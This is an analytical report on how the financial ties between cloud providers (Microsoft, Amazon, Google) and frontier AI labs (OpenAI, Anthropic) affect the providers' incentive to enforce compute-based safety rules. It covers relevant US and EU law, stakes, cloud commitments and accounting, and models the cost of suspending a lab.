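# Cloud Companies' Financial Ties to Frontier AI Labs and Their Willingness to Enforce Safety Rules

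## What cloud providers could enforce and what the law now asks of them

Microsoft, Amazon and Google are hyperscalers, companies that rent out computing power from very large data centres. Their largest customers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI, Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, and the cloud providers and labs have contracts with each other worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Google also competes with both labs through its Gemini models.

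Some proposals for governing AI would have cloud providers report, limit or cut off a lab that breaks safety rules. That is a lot to ask of a company whose revenue grows with the lab's. This section explains what such enforcement would involve and how much of it the law already requires, before the report turns to the financial ties.

### Why the data centre is a point of control

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more, running for weeks or months, mostly in one place. Each use of the finished model, called inference, also requires chips. Labs mostly rent this computing power, known as compute, because few companies can afford the buildings, power supply and cooling, and large operators run them more cheaply than small ones.

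*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) builds a proposal on this dependence. It argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny access to it. Anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can pass it on, whereas chips stay in a data center whose operator can lock a customer out. There are also few such operators, and each tends to serve several AI companies, so a regulator who works through them has fewer companies to deal with.

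Governments already use private companies this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding when the rules require it, and banks have to know their customers and act against illicit money flows. A company in this position is usually called a gatekeeper, meaning a private party that can prevent another's misconduct by withholding a service or approval the other needs.

Enforcement by cloud providers works less well when AI developers own their data centres, as Google does for training Gemini and as some other developers do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a company could not avoid them by saying it is not a customer. That closes the loophole on paper, but a company checking its own training runs is not meaningfully acting as a gatekeeper.

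### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers, meant to complement rather than replace rules on AI developers.

As a securer, the provider protects the lab's systems, for instance by using guards, access controls and firewalls to stop thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that ordinary measures would probably stop opportunistic attackers if the lab did its part, but not well-funded, persistent experts.

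As a record keeper, a cloud provider stores information on who used how much compute and when. If an AI system later causes serious harm, investigators can use those records to trace who built it.

Verification takes more effort because the provider has to check what a lab reports. Suppose the law requires a lab to notify the government before any training run above a certain size, and the lab says it is only training several small models. The provider compares that statement with how the lab is actually using the provider's machines and flags any mismatch.

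An enforcer acts on a violation. It might withhold the chips for a very large training run until the lab proves it has notified the government.

Providers can do much of this without reading the customer's code. They can verify who the customer is, though that takes a rigorous identity process. They also meter usage for billing and monitor hardware for maintenance. Heim and colleagues judge that such data is probably enough to tell large-scale training from large-scale inference and to estimate how much compute a job has used. For example, 50,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. That is more than the 10²⁶ at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report their models.

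If a lab splits its work between two providers, each provider's count may understate the lab's total computing use. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report usage in a standard form, so that someone can add up the figures.

Cloud providers cannot verify other facts without direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues give as examples the kind of data a lab trains on and whether it ran a particular safety evaluation. They hope that "confidential computing", a set of techniques that could let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, will eventually help, but in 2024 it still needed research.

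This limit seems more important than the paper's fairly optimistic tone suggests. Safety rules for frontier labs mostly require them to test models for dangerous abilities and act on the results. A provider can tell that a lab is training a very large model, but not that the lab skipped testing whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. It would have to rely on a regulator, an auditor or a whistleblower to report that kind of violation. Heim and colleagues allow for this by separating verification from enforcement, partly because a provider may act on information it did not gather itself.

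### From a report to a broken contract

Once a provider does learn of a violation, it has a range of responses. Heim and colleagues describe most of them. In rough order of what they cost the lab:

1. The provider reports the violation to a regulator. The lab loses no compute, though an investigation may follow.
2. It refuses extra capacity. Current work goes on, but the next big training run has to wait.
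3. It limits use, by slowing access, reducing the number of chips or turning off one suspicious job while it looks into the matter. Banks do something similar when they hold a payment for review.
4. It suspends the account. Training stops, and so do any of the lab's products that run on the same provider's machines.
5. It ends the contract. The lab has to find a new home for its work, and the provider gives up whatever the lab had still promised to buy.

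The order isn't strict. A lab racing to release its next model might prefer a three-day suspension to a six-month wait for new chips.

Heim and colleagues rate account-level enforcement as highly feasible, since providers control their own hardware and already revoke access to accounts. But in 2024, providers could not identify and block only one particular model without direct access to the customer's code or data. A provider worried about one model among several may therefore have to choose between doing little and taking paying users offline along with that model.

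### What US law requires

The federal government came closest to giving cloud companies a formal role in AI safety with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. Domestic developers of the largest models and owners of very large computing clusters had to report to the government themselves. Even while the order was in force, it did not require cloud companies to report on American labs' training. Heim and colleagues proposed extending the cloud providers' duties to cover domestic customers.

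That step never happened. The trade publication CIO Dive notes that President Trump rescinded the Biden-era AI rules early in his second term. He revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025.

Commerce proposed the customer-identification rule on January 29, 2024. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, it would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect "know your customer" information. The revocation of Order 14110 did not remove the rule's whole legal basis. The proposal also rested on Executive Order 13984, a 2021 order about malicious cyber activity that Trump had signed, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised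 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which uses a copy of the text made in March 2025. Commerce appears not to have finalised or formally withdrawn the rule since.

Binding duties have come instead from export control. In January 2026 the Bureau still did not count providing cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). That month the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Bureau regulate remote access to controlled chips. The bill was still before Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). In November the Bureau used its existing powers to regulate the chips and what data centres do with them.

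The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will supply a significant amount of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant amount at 12 million points of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of chip power, at one data centre or across linked ones. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a tiny cluster by frontier standards.

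A data centre abroad also needs a licence if, after the original sale, it starts using chips it already has to serve such a customer. Data centres that were already serving such a customer have 90 days to get a licence. Operators must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

The US now has a rule that requires some data-centre operators to check a customer, compare its use with a compute threshold and refuse service above that threshold without a licence. This is much of what Heim and colleagues had in mind. But the rule's restrictions on customers depend on where a customer has its headquarters, not on how carefully it trains its models, so they do not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American companies.

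Federal policy towards domestic labs relies on consent. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, calls for a voluntary framework under which AI developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's statement that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

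On September 29, Trump and a group of technology executives signed an accord that is also voluntary, though he called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The promises cover each company's own conduct, not its customers'. The article's list of signers includes the heads of Google and Anthropic and the president of OpenAI, but nobody from Microsoft or Amazon.

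California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the best-known state laws on frontier AI, put their duties on developers rather than on cloud providers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a frontier model, and to keep the ability to shut down those customers' resources promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

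### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is stricter with labs than any US federal law, but it does not require the cloud companies that rent them chips to check on them or cut them off. The Act requires developers, which it calls "providers", to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If a developer falls short, the European Commission can require it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

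Cloud companies have other obligations in Europe, some of them demanding. Data-protection law governs how they handle personal data, cybersecurity law requires them to manage risks and report incidents, and owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy performance. A regulator could use this information to find out how much electricity a data centre consumed, but would learn very little about whether a training run there was safe.

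### Enforcement as a choice

None of these measures, American or European, requires a provider to stop a domestic lab's training run because the lab has broken a safety rule. A court order or sanctions can force a provider to drop a customer, but these general powers are no substitute for a standing duty. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider could write safety conditions into its terms of service and enforce them without waiting for any government. A provider that cuts off a lab without a contract clause allowing it to do so may have to pay damages.

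If a provider can choose whether to enforce its rules, a lab has to guess whether it would. Game theorists call a threat credible if carrying it out would still be in the threatening party's interest when the time came. Suppose a provider warns a lab that it will suspend the lab's account if the lab trains a model before completing certain tests, and the lab trains it anyway. By suspending the account, the provider would lose rent and perhaps some of the value of its stake in the lab, and it might be sued. If it backed down, it could face embarrassment or liability. If backing down would hurt the provider less, the lab can work that out in advance and ignore the warning. A legal duty backed by a large fine would make backing down less attractive, but no such fine currently applies to a domestic lab's training run.

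## How much Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn when OpenAI and Anthropic grow

A provider's losses from suspending a lab would depend on how it makes money from that lab. Providers rent computing power to the labs, own shares in them and resell their models. Microsoft also collects a percentage of OpenAI's sales and builds its own products on OpenAI's technology.

Microsoft reports its revenue from OpenAI because accounting rules treat the two as related parties, but Amazon and Google don't publish their revenue from Anthropic. Much of what outsiders know about those deals comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for a stock-market listing.

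### Shares in the labs

An equity stake is part ownership of a company. If a lab's sales grow and investors pay more for its shares, every existing holder's stake is worth more, though holders don't receive that gain in cash unless they sell.

Microsoft has the largest stake. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it put Microsoft's holding at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion (OpenAI, 2025). By June 2026, the restructuring and OpenAI's later fundraising had diluted the holding to about 25%, according to Microsoft's annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2026). Microsoft had by then paid $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had promised, so at the October price its stake was worth more than ten times what it had paid.

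Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). It invested $10 billion of that in the second quarter of 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes an April 2026 deal under which Amazon would pay $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones. The other $5 billion Amazon paid that quarter may have been part of the conditional $20 billion or a separate purchase. Fortune (2026) notes that Amazon does not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owns, but Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that its stake is capped at 12%.

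The size of Google's investment in Anthropic is less certain. Parameter, a finance site, puts its stake at about 14% and its total pledges at up to $40 billion, but gives little support for either number. The conditions are better documented. According to Rijo, Anthropic's filings show that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and has a $10 billion option to buy shares. Amazon's milestones and Google's targets both concern sales, so Anthropic can raise more from the two companies if its sales grow faster.

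Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. By June, 24/7 Wall St.'s *$960 Billion* (2026) was discussing a listing at about that price. A 12% stake would be worth about $46 billion at the February price and $115 billion at the June price. Amazon would have to sell shares to spend that gain, and a bad year at Anthropic could wipe it out.

### Compute commitments and the backlog

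A compute commitment is a customer's promise to buy a stated amount of computing services over several years. The provider records revenue only as it delivers those services. Until then, it reports the amount as contract backlog, labeled "remaining performance obligation" in US accounts.

OpenAI's best-known commitment, made in the October 2025 agreement, is to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In January 2026 OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's commercial backlog, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript and summary of that month's earnings call. The backlog was then $625 billion, so OpenAI's share was about $281 billion. Microsoft told worried analysts that the other 55% had grown 28% in a year and came from many industries and regions.

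OpenAI's share has probably fallen since. On Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said the backlog had grown 84% in a year to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. The total a year earlier was therefore about $368 billion. Even if none of that was OpenAI's, other customers' contracts would have grown to only about $461 billion, so OpenAI accounted for at least $217 billion, roughly a third of the new total. The backlog was almost unchanged at $677 billion at the end of September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results.

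The commitment is already producing a lot of revenue. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, including revenue-sharing payments. It took in another $10 billion in the September quarter alone. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) points out that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, or from search and advertising.

OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June and $7.2 billion at the end of September, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). The later sum is a little over two months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at the September quarter's pace. That looks more like ordinary billing than a customer falling behind on payments, though it is a large amount to be owed by a company that loses money.

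Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon Web Services through April 2036. It committed $30 billion to Microsoft Azure in November 2025, and Parameter reports a five-year, $200 billion deal with Google Cloud, which would bring the total to $340 billion. However, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes the three companies at least $269 billion. The lower figure may exclude spending that Anthropic can still cancel, or money it has already spent. If the Amazon and Microsoft commitments count in full, Google's guaranteed part would be closer to $130 billion than $200 billion.

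Anthropic's two largest contracts are with Google and Amazon, but both companies' filings report them only as part of larger totals, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. AWS had a backlog of $578 billion at the end of September 2026, according to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a report on Amazon's earnings call. If that backlog included Anthropic's whole $110 billion commitment, Anthropic would account for about 19% of it.

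Amazon sells to OpenAI too. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025, and in February 2026 the companies announced that they would add $100 billion to the contract over eight years. Amazon said at the same time that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once certain conditions were met.

Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic bring in rent and also give it two large customers for Trainium, the AI chip it designs as an alternative to Nvidia's. Amazon reported in its first-quarter 2026 results that OpenAI would use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts. Amazon plans to sell the chips outside its own cloud by the end of 2027, and having two frontier labs as users should make that easier.

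AWS earned $17.77 billion of operating income on $45.98 billion of sales in the September 2026 quarter, a margin of 39%, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Anthropic's $110 billion, if spread evenly over ten years, would bring in $11 billion a year and, at that margin, a bit over $4 billion of annual operating income. This is a rough estimate, because the real margin on such a large contract is probably thinner and spending may start low and rise. By comparison, Amazon's paper gain on its Anthropic shares in the first quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion before tax.

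### Investment that comes back as cloud purchases

A provider can invest in a lab that then spends the money on the provider's cloud. Suppose Amazon buys $5 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab spends the full $5 billion at AWS. Amazon gets its cash back and reports $5 billion of revenue as it supplies the service. At the 39% margin, supplying the service costs about $3.1 billion, so Amazon has exchanged that amount in running costs for shares priced at $5 billion. Its cloud business also appears to have grown faster.

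Critics think demand that cloud companies finance themselves accounts for a lot of the AI boom. The writer Ed Zitron argues that much of Microsoft's AI revenue is OpenAI's computing bill presented as growth, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. The revenue is real, since OpenAI does use the machines, but critics worry that this demand could vanish when the cloud companies stop investing.

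The amounts involved suggest that this is a real effect but not the main one. Microsoft has paid about $12 billion into OpenAI since 2019, and OpenAI brought it twice that in fiscal 2026 alone. Most of the money must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors. The same comparison can be made for each pair by setting everything the provider has paid or promised to invest against what the lab has promised to buy:

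- For Microsoft and OpenAI, it is $13 billion against $250 billion, or about 5%.
- For Microsoft and Anthropic, it is up to $5 billion against $30 billion, or 17%.
- For Google and Anthropic, it is up to $40 billion against a reported $200 billion, or 20%.
- For Amazon and Anthropic, it is $33 billion to $38 billion, if Anthropic meets every milestone, against $110 billion. That is about a third.
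- For Amazon and OpenAI, it is up to $50 billion against $138 billion, or 36%.

Amazon's deals are the most circular by this measure, but Anthropic doesn't currently seem to need the money to pay its cloud bills. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. That could change as its bills grow, because Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion.

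Some suppliers lend money instead of buying shares. Broadcom, which works with Google on its AI chips, holds $42 billion of notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the balance instead of being paid in cash.

### Revenue share, resale and rights to the technology

A revenue share is a contractual right to a percentage of another company's sales. Only Microsoft is known to have one with a frontier lab. It receives a percentage of OpenAI's revenue, so it earns more when more people subscribe to ChatGPT, even if the extra computing runs on another company's servers.

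Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would keep making these payments until an independent panel verified that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Under new terms that Microsoft announced in April 2026, OpenAI pays the same percentage through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't give the percentage or the cap. Press reports have usually put the percentage at 20%, which would give Microsoft $200 million of every additional $1 billion in OpenAI's revenue.

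If OpenAI looks certain to reach the cap before 2030, Microsoft has less incentive to want faster growth, because it would collect the same total, only sooner. If OpenAI looks likely to fall short, each extra sale still adds to what Microsoft will collect.

Under the old terms, Microsoft also paid OpenAI some of its revenue. The April amendment ended these payments, which should make reselling OpenAI's models more profitable for Microsoft. However, OpenAI can now offer all its products on rival clouds.

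Microsoft, Amazon and Google all resell Claude to business customers. A bank that already uses AWS, for example, can buy access to Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, instead of signing a separate contract with Anthropic. Amazon can then earn money on the sale of the model, on the computing that runs it and on any other services the bank uses with it.

Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. That is about $7.8 billion of the $16.3 billion Anthropic earned in that period. Neither Amazon nor Google appears to publish what share of these sales it keeps.

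Microsoft's other special right is a licence to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The April amendment made it non-exclusive, so OpenAI can license the same technology to others. Microsoft benefits from the licence through products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work with more than 30 million paid seats. When OpenAI spends more on research and its models improve, Microsoft can put the better models into software it already sells.

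Microsoft has tried to get more out of this licence. According to The Next Web, Jay Parikh, who runs one of Microsoft's engineering groups, told staff in a memo to default to an OpenAI model because this "helps us get greater value from our token investment." Microsoft does not publish its earnings from the licence, and the value may shrink as it replaces OpenAI's models with its own cheaper ones for routine tasks. Public accounts of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic mention no comparable licence to its technology.

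### The five relationships side by side

The table separates money a provider has paid into a lab from money it has only promised. The last figure for each provider and lab is what the lab has promised to spend.

| Provider and lab | Provider's stake | Paid into the lab | Promised or conditional | Lab's compute commitment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% (October 2025), about 25% (June 2026) | $11.9bn (June 2026) | $1.1bn | Additional $250bn of Azure (October 2025) | OpenAI, Microsoft |
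| Amazon and Anthropic | Undisclosed, capped at 12% (October 2026) | $18bn (October 2026) | Up to $20bn on commercial milestones (April 2026), part of which Amazon may have paid | At least $110bn through April 2036 | EconoTimes, Rijo, AllMind |
| Google and Anthropic | Reported at about 14% (2026) | No clear public total | Up to $40bn in all, $30bn of which Google can tie to revenue targets | Reported $200bn over five years | Parameter, Rijo |
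| Microsoft and Anthropic | Undisclosed | Part of the promised sum (February 2026) | Up to $5bn in all (November 2025) | $30bn of Azure (November 2025) | AllMind |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Undisclosed | $15bn due at the start (February 2026) | $35bn on conditions (February 2026) | $138bn, including about 2 gigawatts of Trainium | The companies' announcements, Amazon |

### How dependent Microsoft looks depends on the denominator

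The $24.1 billion was 7% of Microsoft's total revenue in fiscal 2026 and, by one estimate, about 70% of its AI revenue.

| Compared with | Fiscal 2026 total | OpenAI's share | September 2026 quarter total | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Microsoft revenue | $331.8bn | 7% | $92.3bn | 11% |
| Microsoft Cloud | $214.4bn | 11% | $63.9bn | 16% |
| Azure | Just over $100bn | Up to 24% | $33.2bn | Up to 30% |
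| AI business | About $34bn (estimate) | About 70% | No estimate | No estimate |

The Microsoft Cloud and Azure shares assume that Microsoft counts all its OpenAI revenue in each. The Azure share is probably too high, because some of that money is a share of OpenAI's revenue rather than payment for computing. The Microsoft Cloud share is consistent with Hood's July statement that nearly 90% of the division's annual revenue came from customers other than frontier labs. She was responding to the concern about concentration, and chose a total that includes Office subscriptions.

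The estimate that OpenAI accounts for 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue is much less certain. Microsoft announced in April 2026 that its AI business had passed an annual rate of $37 billion, up 123% in a year, but it has rarely published such a total. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg assumed that the growth rate held and estimated about $34 billion for the fiscal year. OpenAI's share would be 60% if the true figure were $40 billion, and 80% if it were $30 billion. The estimate also assumes that Microsoft's definition of AI revenue covers everything OpenAI pays it. It seems safer to say only that OpenAI accounts for more than half.

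Total revenue is the right denominator for judging whether Microsoft could survive without OpenAI, and it clearly could. An executive deciding whether to suspend the account might care more about growth. At the September quarter's pace, OpenAI would bring in $40 billion a year, $16 billion more than in fiscal 2026. Microsoft's total revenue grew by about $50 billion that year, so OpenAI alone could supply roughly a third of a year's growth.

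OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue is also rising. Microsoft stated in its annual report that no customer accounted for more than 10% of its revenue in fiscal 2026, but OpenAI exceeded 10% in the next quarter.

There is no equivalent calculation for Google, and only a crude one for Amazon. AWS's annualized sales were $184 billion in September 2026, so an average of $11 billion a year from Anthropic would be 6% of that. Payments in any given year could be well above or below the average.

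### Why the same rise in value reaches profit differently

In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon reported a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic while Microsoft reported a $3.1 billion loss from OpenAI, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*. Investors were raising the valuations of both labs at the time, and the difference came from how the two companies accounted for their stakes.

Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI using the equity method. US companies generally use this method when they have significant influence over another company but don't control it, which usually means owning between 20% and 50%. The investor records its share of the other company's profits and losses but doesn't record changes in the market price of the shares. OpenAI loses money, so for years the stake reduced Microsoft's profit even as it became more valuable.

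Microsoft applies a variant called hypothetical liquidation at book value. Each period, it calculates what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at the values in OpenAI's accounts, then records the change from the previous period as income or loss. Those accounts largely leave out what investors are paying for, such as ChatGPT's expected future sales.

Microsoft can still record a gain when OpenAI sells new shares at a high price. In a simplified example, an investor owns a quarter of a lab with $10 billion of net assets and records its stake at $2.5 billion. The lab then sells new shares, equal to 10% of the enlarged company, to outsiders for $20 billion. The investor's stake shrinks to 22.5%, but the lab now has $30 billion of net assets, so the recorded value of the stake rises to $6.75 billion and the investor records a gain of $4.25 billion. It would have recorded no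 gain if the market price had doubled without a sale of new shares.

This "dilution gain" explains most of Microsoft's swing from net losses of $4.8 billion on its OpenAI investment in fiscal 2025 to net gains of $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026, which was mainly due to the October 2025 restructuring. Microsoft reported that the investment added $7.6 billion to net income in the December 2025 quarter. By September 2026, the quarterly effect had fallen to $0.2 billion. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft carried all its equity-method holdings on its books at a combined $12.0 billion, although the OpenAI stake alone had been worth about $135 billion eight months earlier.

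Under fair-value accounting, the investor instead revalues its holding at the market price and records any gain or loss in its profit. Shares in a private company have no daily price, so US rules let an investor keep them at cost and adjust their value when a sale of similar shares reveals a new price. This is a separate method with a similar effect, since profit still jumps after a funding round.

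Amazon's results fit this pattern. Of its $16.8 billion pre-tax gain in the first quarter of 2026, $12.3 billion came from revaluing its holdings after Anthropic's latest funding round. Amazon told Fortune that the markup was triggered by the round and the conversion of some of its notes into preferred stock. Taxed at the federal rate of 21%, the $16.8 billion gain would make up about 44% of Amazon's $30.25 billion net income that quarter. Such gains are irregular, however. Amazon's net income fell 2.4% in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because a $9.5 billion gain from a year earlier did not recur, even though AWS grew at its fastest rate in nearly five years.

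Microsoft's profit for the June 2026 quarter included a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake, about half of what its much larger OpenAI stake produced in the whole fiscal year. No comparable figure for Google's Anthropic stake appears to be public.

The rise in Anthropic's value that produced these gains also caused a loss in its own accounts. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, so the amount it owed the noteholders rose as its shares became more valuable. According to Mowshowitz, the paper loss was about $80 billion, though the business was bringing in more cash than it spent.

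If Anthropic listed its shares, they would have a daily market price, and changes in that price would tend to affect the quarterly results of the companies that own them. If Amazon suspended Anthropic's account and the share price fell by a third, Amazon would probably have to report the loss in its next results. If Microsoft did the same to OpenAI, Microsoft's shareholders could lose as much or more, but its reported profit would include very little of the fall in the stake's market value.

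## The case that these ties make enforcement unlikely

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to check what labs do and act on violations, but they doubt that a provider with close ties to a lab would do this honestly. When provider and lab are partners or the same company, they see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain when AI advances quickly. Their examples are Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. They wrote this in March 2024, before the companies signed most of their largest contracts.

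This problem undercuts the reason for involving providers at all. Heim and colleagues propose that providers verify labs' reports partly because labs have a growing incentive to obscure what they are doing. Verification by a provider helps only if the provider has less to lose from an honest answer than the lab does. They suggest remedies including spot checks, whistleblower protections and rules to keep providers independent of their customers.

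The argument is stronger if it doesn't assume collusion, which suggests two companies agreeing to deceive a regulator. Enforcement can fail even if everyone acts in good faith, as long as the provider weighs what enforcing would cost it against what enforcing would save it.

### The provider's decision as an inequality

Suppose a provider learns that a lab has broken a safety rule. If it considers only its own finances, it will enforce the rule when:

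M + (s × D) + F < (h × H) + (q × P)

The left side is the cost of enforcing:

- M is the lost contract margin, meaning the revenue the provider gives up minus the running costs it saves.
- s is the share of the lab that the provider owns.
- D is the fall in the lab's total value that enforcement causes. It leaves out any fall that would have happened anyway, for example because the violation became public.
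- F is lost future business, the profit on later work that the lab takes elsewhere or never buys.

The right side is what the provider saves by enforcing:

- H is the expected harm that enforcement prevents, which is the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of that harm.
- h is the fraction of that harm that would fall on the provider itself.
- P is the penalty for failing to act, including fines, damages and lost reputation.
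- q is the chance that someone catches the provider failing to act.

A cloud provider that owned no shares in a lab would also face M and F. Owning shares adds s × D, which can be very large for Microsoft.

### A one-month suspension of OpenAI

Bishop reported that Microsoft took in about $10 billion from OpenAI in the September 2026 quarter, which works out to about $3.3 billion a month. Microsoft doesn't publish its margin on that revenue (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*), but its company-wide operating margin that quarter was 50% (AlphaSense, *Microsoft Corp Earnings*). If the margin on OpenAI's business is the same, M is about $1.7 billion. The true loss could be larger, up to the full $3.3 billion, because Microsoft would save on electricity during a suspension but still have to pay for the chips and buildings.

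OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). At that valuation, Microsoft's 25% stake is worth $312.5 billion. If the suspension cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the stake would lose about $31.3 billion.

Before counting future business and Microsoft's own share of any harm, enforcing would cost Microsoft $32.9 billion, 95% of it from its stake. To make enforcing the better financial choice, the penalty for not enforcing would have to exceed that cost divided by the chance of being caught. That is $66 billion at a 50% chance and $329 billion at a 10% chance, the latter being about Microsoft's total revenue in fiscal 2026. No such fine exists today, so the actual penalty is whatever a lawsuit or bad publicity would cost.

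The 10% fall is the weakest estimate here. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year in the autumn, so losing every sale for a month would cost it about $4.2 billion, or a third of 1% of its value. Its value would fall by 10% only if investors expected lasting damage, such as customers switching permanently to Claude or Gemini, or Microsoft suspending OpenAI again. A 10% fall seems plausible for a lab in a close race, but so does a fall of 2% or 3%. Even then, Microsoft would lose more on its stake than on anything else, since a fall of just over half a percent is enough to match the lost margin.

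Microsoft could also lose future business. If OpenAI responded to enforcement by moving a tenth of its $250 billion Azure commitment elsewhere, Microsoft would lose $25 billion of revenue over several years and, at the same 50% margin, $12.5 billion of profit.

| Assumptions | Cost of enforcing | Penalty needed at a 50% chance of being caught | Penalty needed at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month's usage lost, OpenAI's value falls 10% | $32.9bn | $66bn | $329bn |
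| The same, and OpenAI moves a tenth of its Azure commitment | $45.4bn | $91bn | $454bn |
| Usage deferred, value falls 10% | $31.3bn | $63bn | $313bn |
| Usage deferred, value falls 1% | $3.1bn | $6bn | $31bn |
| Usage lost, value doesn't fall | $1.7bn | $3bn | $17bn |

The deferred cases assume that OpenAI makes up the missing month later, so Microsoft gets its money late instead of losing it. This alone barely changes the result, because the lost margin was only 5% of the cost. But investors would have less reason to lower OpenAI's valuation if its training run finished a month late and nothing else changed. If OpenAI's value fell by only 1%, the necessary penalty would shrink by about nine-tenths, to an amount that a regulator might impose on a company of Microsoft's size.

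OpenAI might not be able to catch up on the same machines. Microsoft's contracts for AI chips mostly cover the chips' whole useful life, according to StatementDog's summary of the January 2026 earnings call, so if a chip sits idle for a month, OpenAI can't make up that month on the same chip later. Microsoft might rent the idle machines to someone else, since AI companies are short of computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a statement in Anthropic's listing documents that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity. How much Microsoft could recover would depend on how quickly another customer could start using the machines.

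Little of a fall in OpenAI's market value would reach Microsoft's reported profit, so executives who cared only about that profit might treat the suspension as a $1.7 billion problem (the last row of the table). But it's hard to believe Microsoft's executives would ignore the other $31 billion, especially with OpenAI planning to list its shares in 2027.

### Why a warning may fail

If OpenAI ignored a warning from Microsoft and trained a model without the required safety tests, Microsoft would have to decide whether to carry out its threat and would be in a worse position than when it gave the warning.

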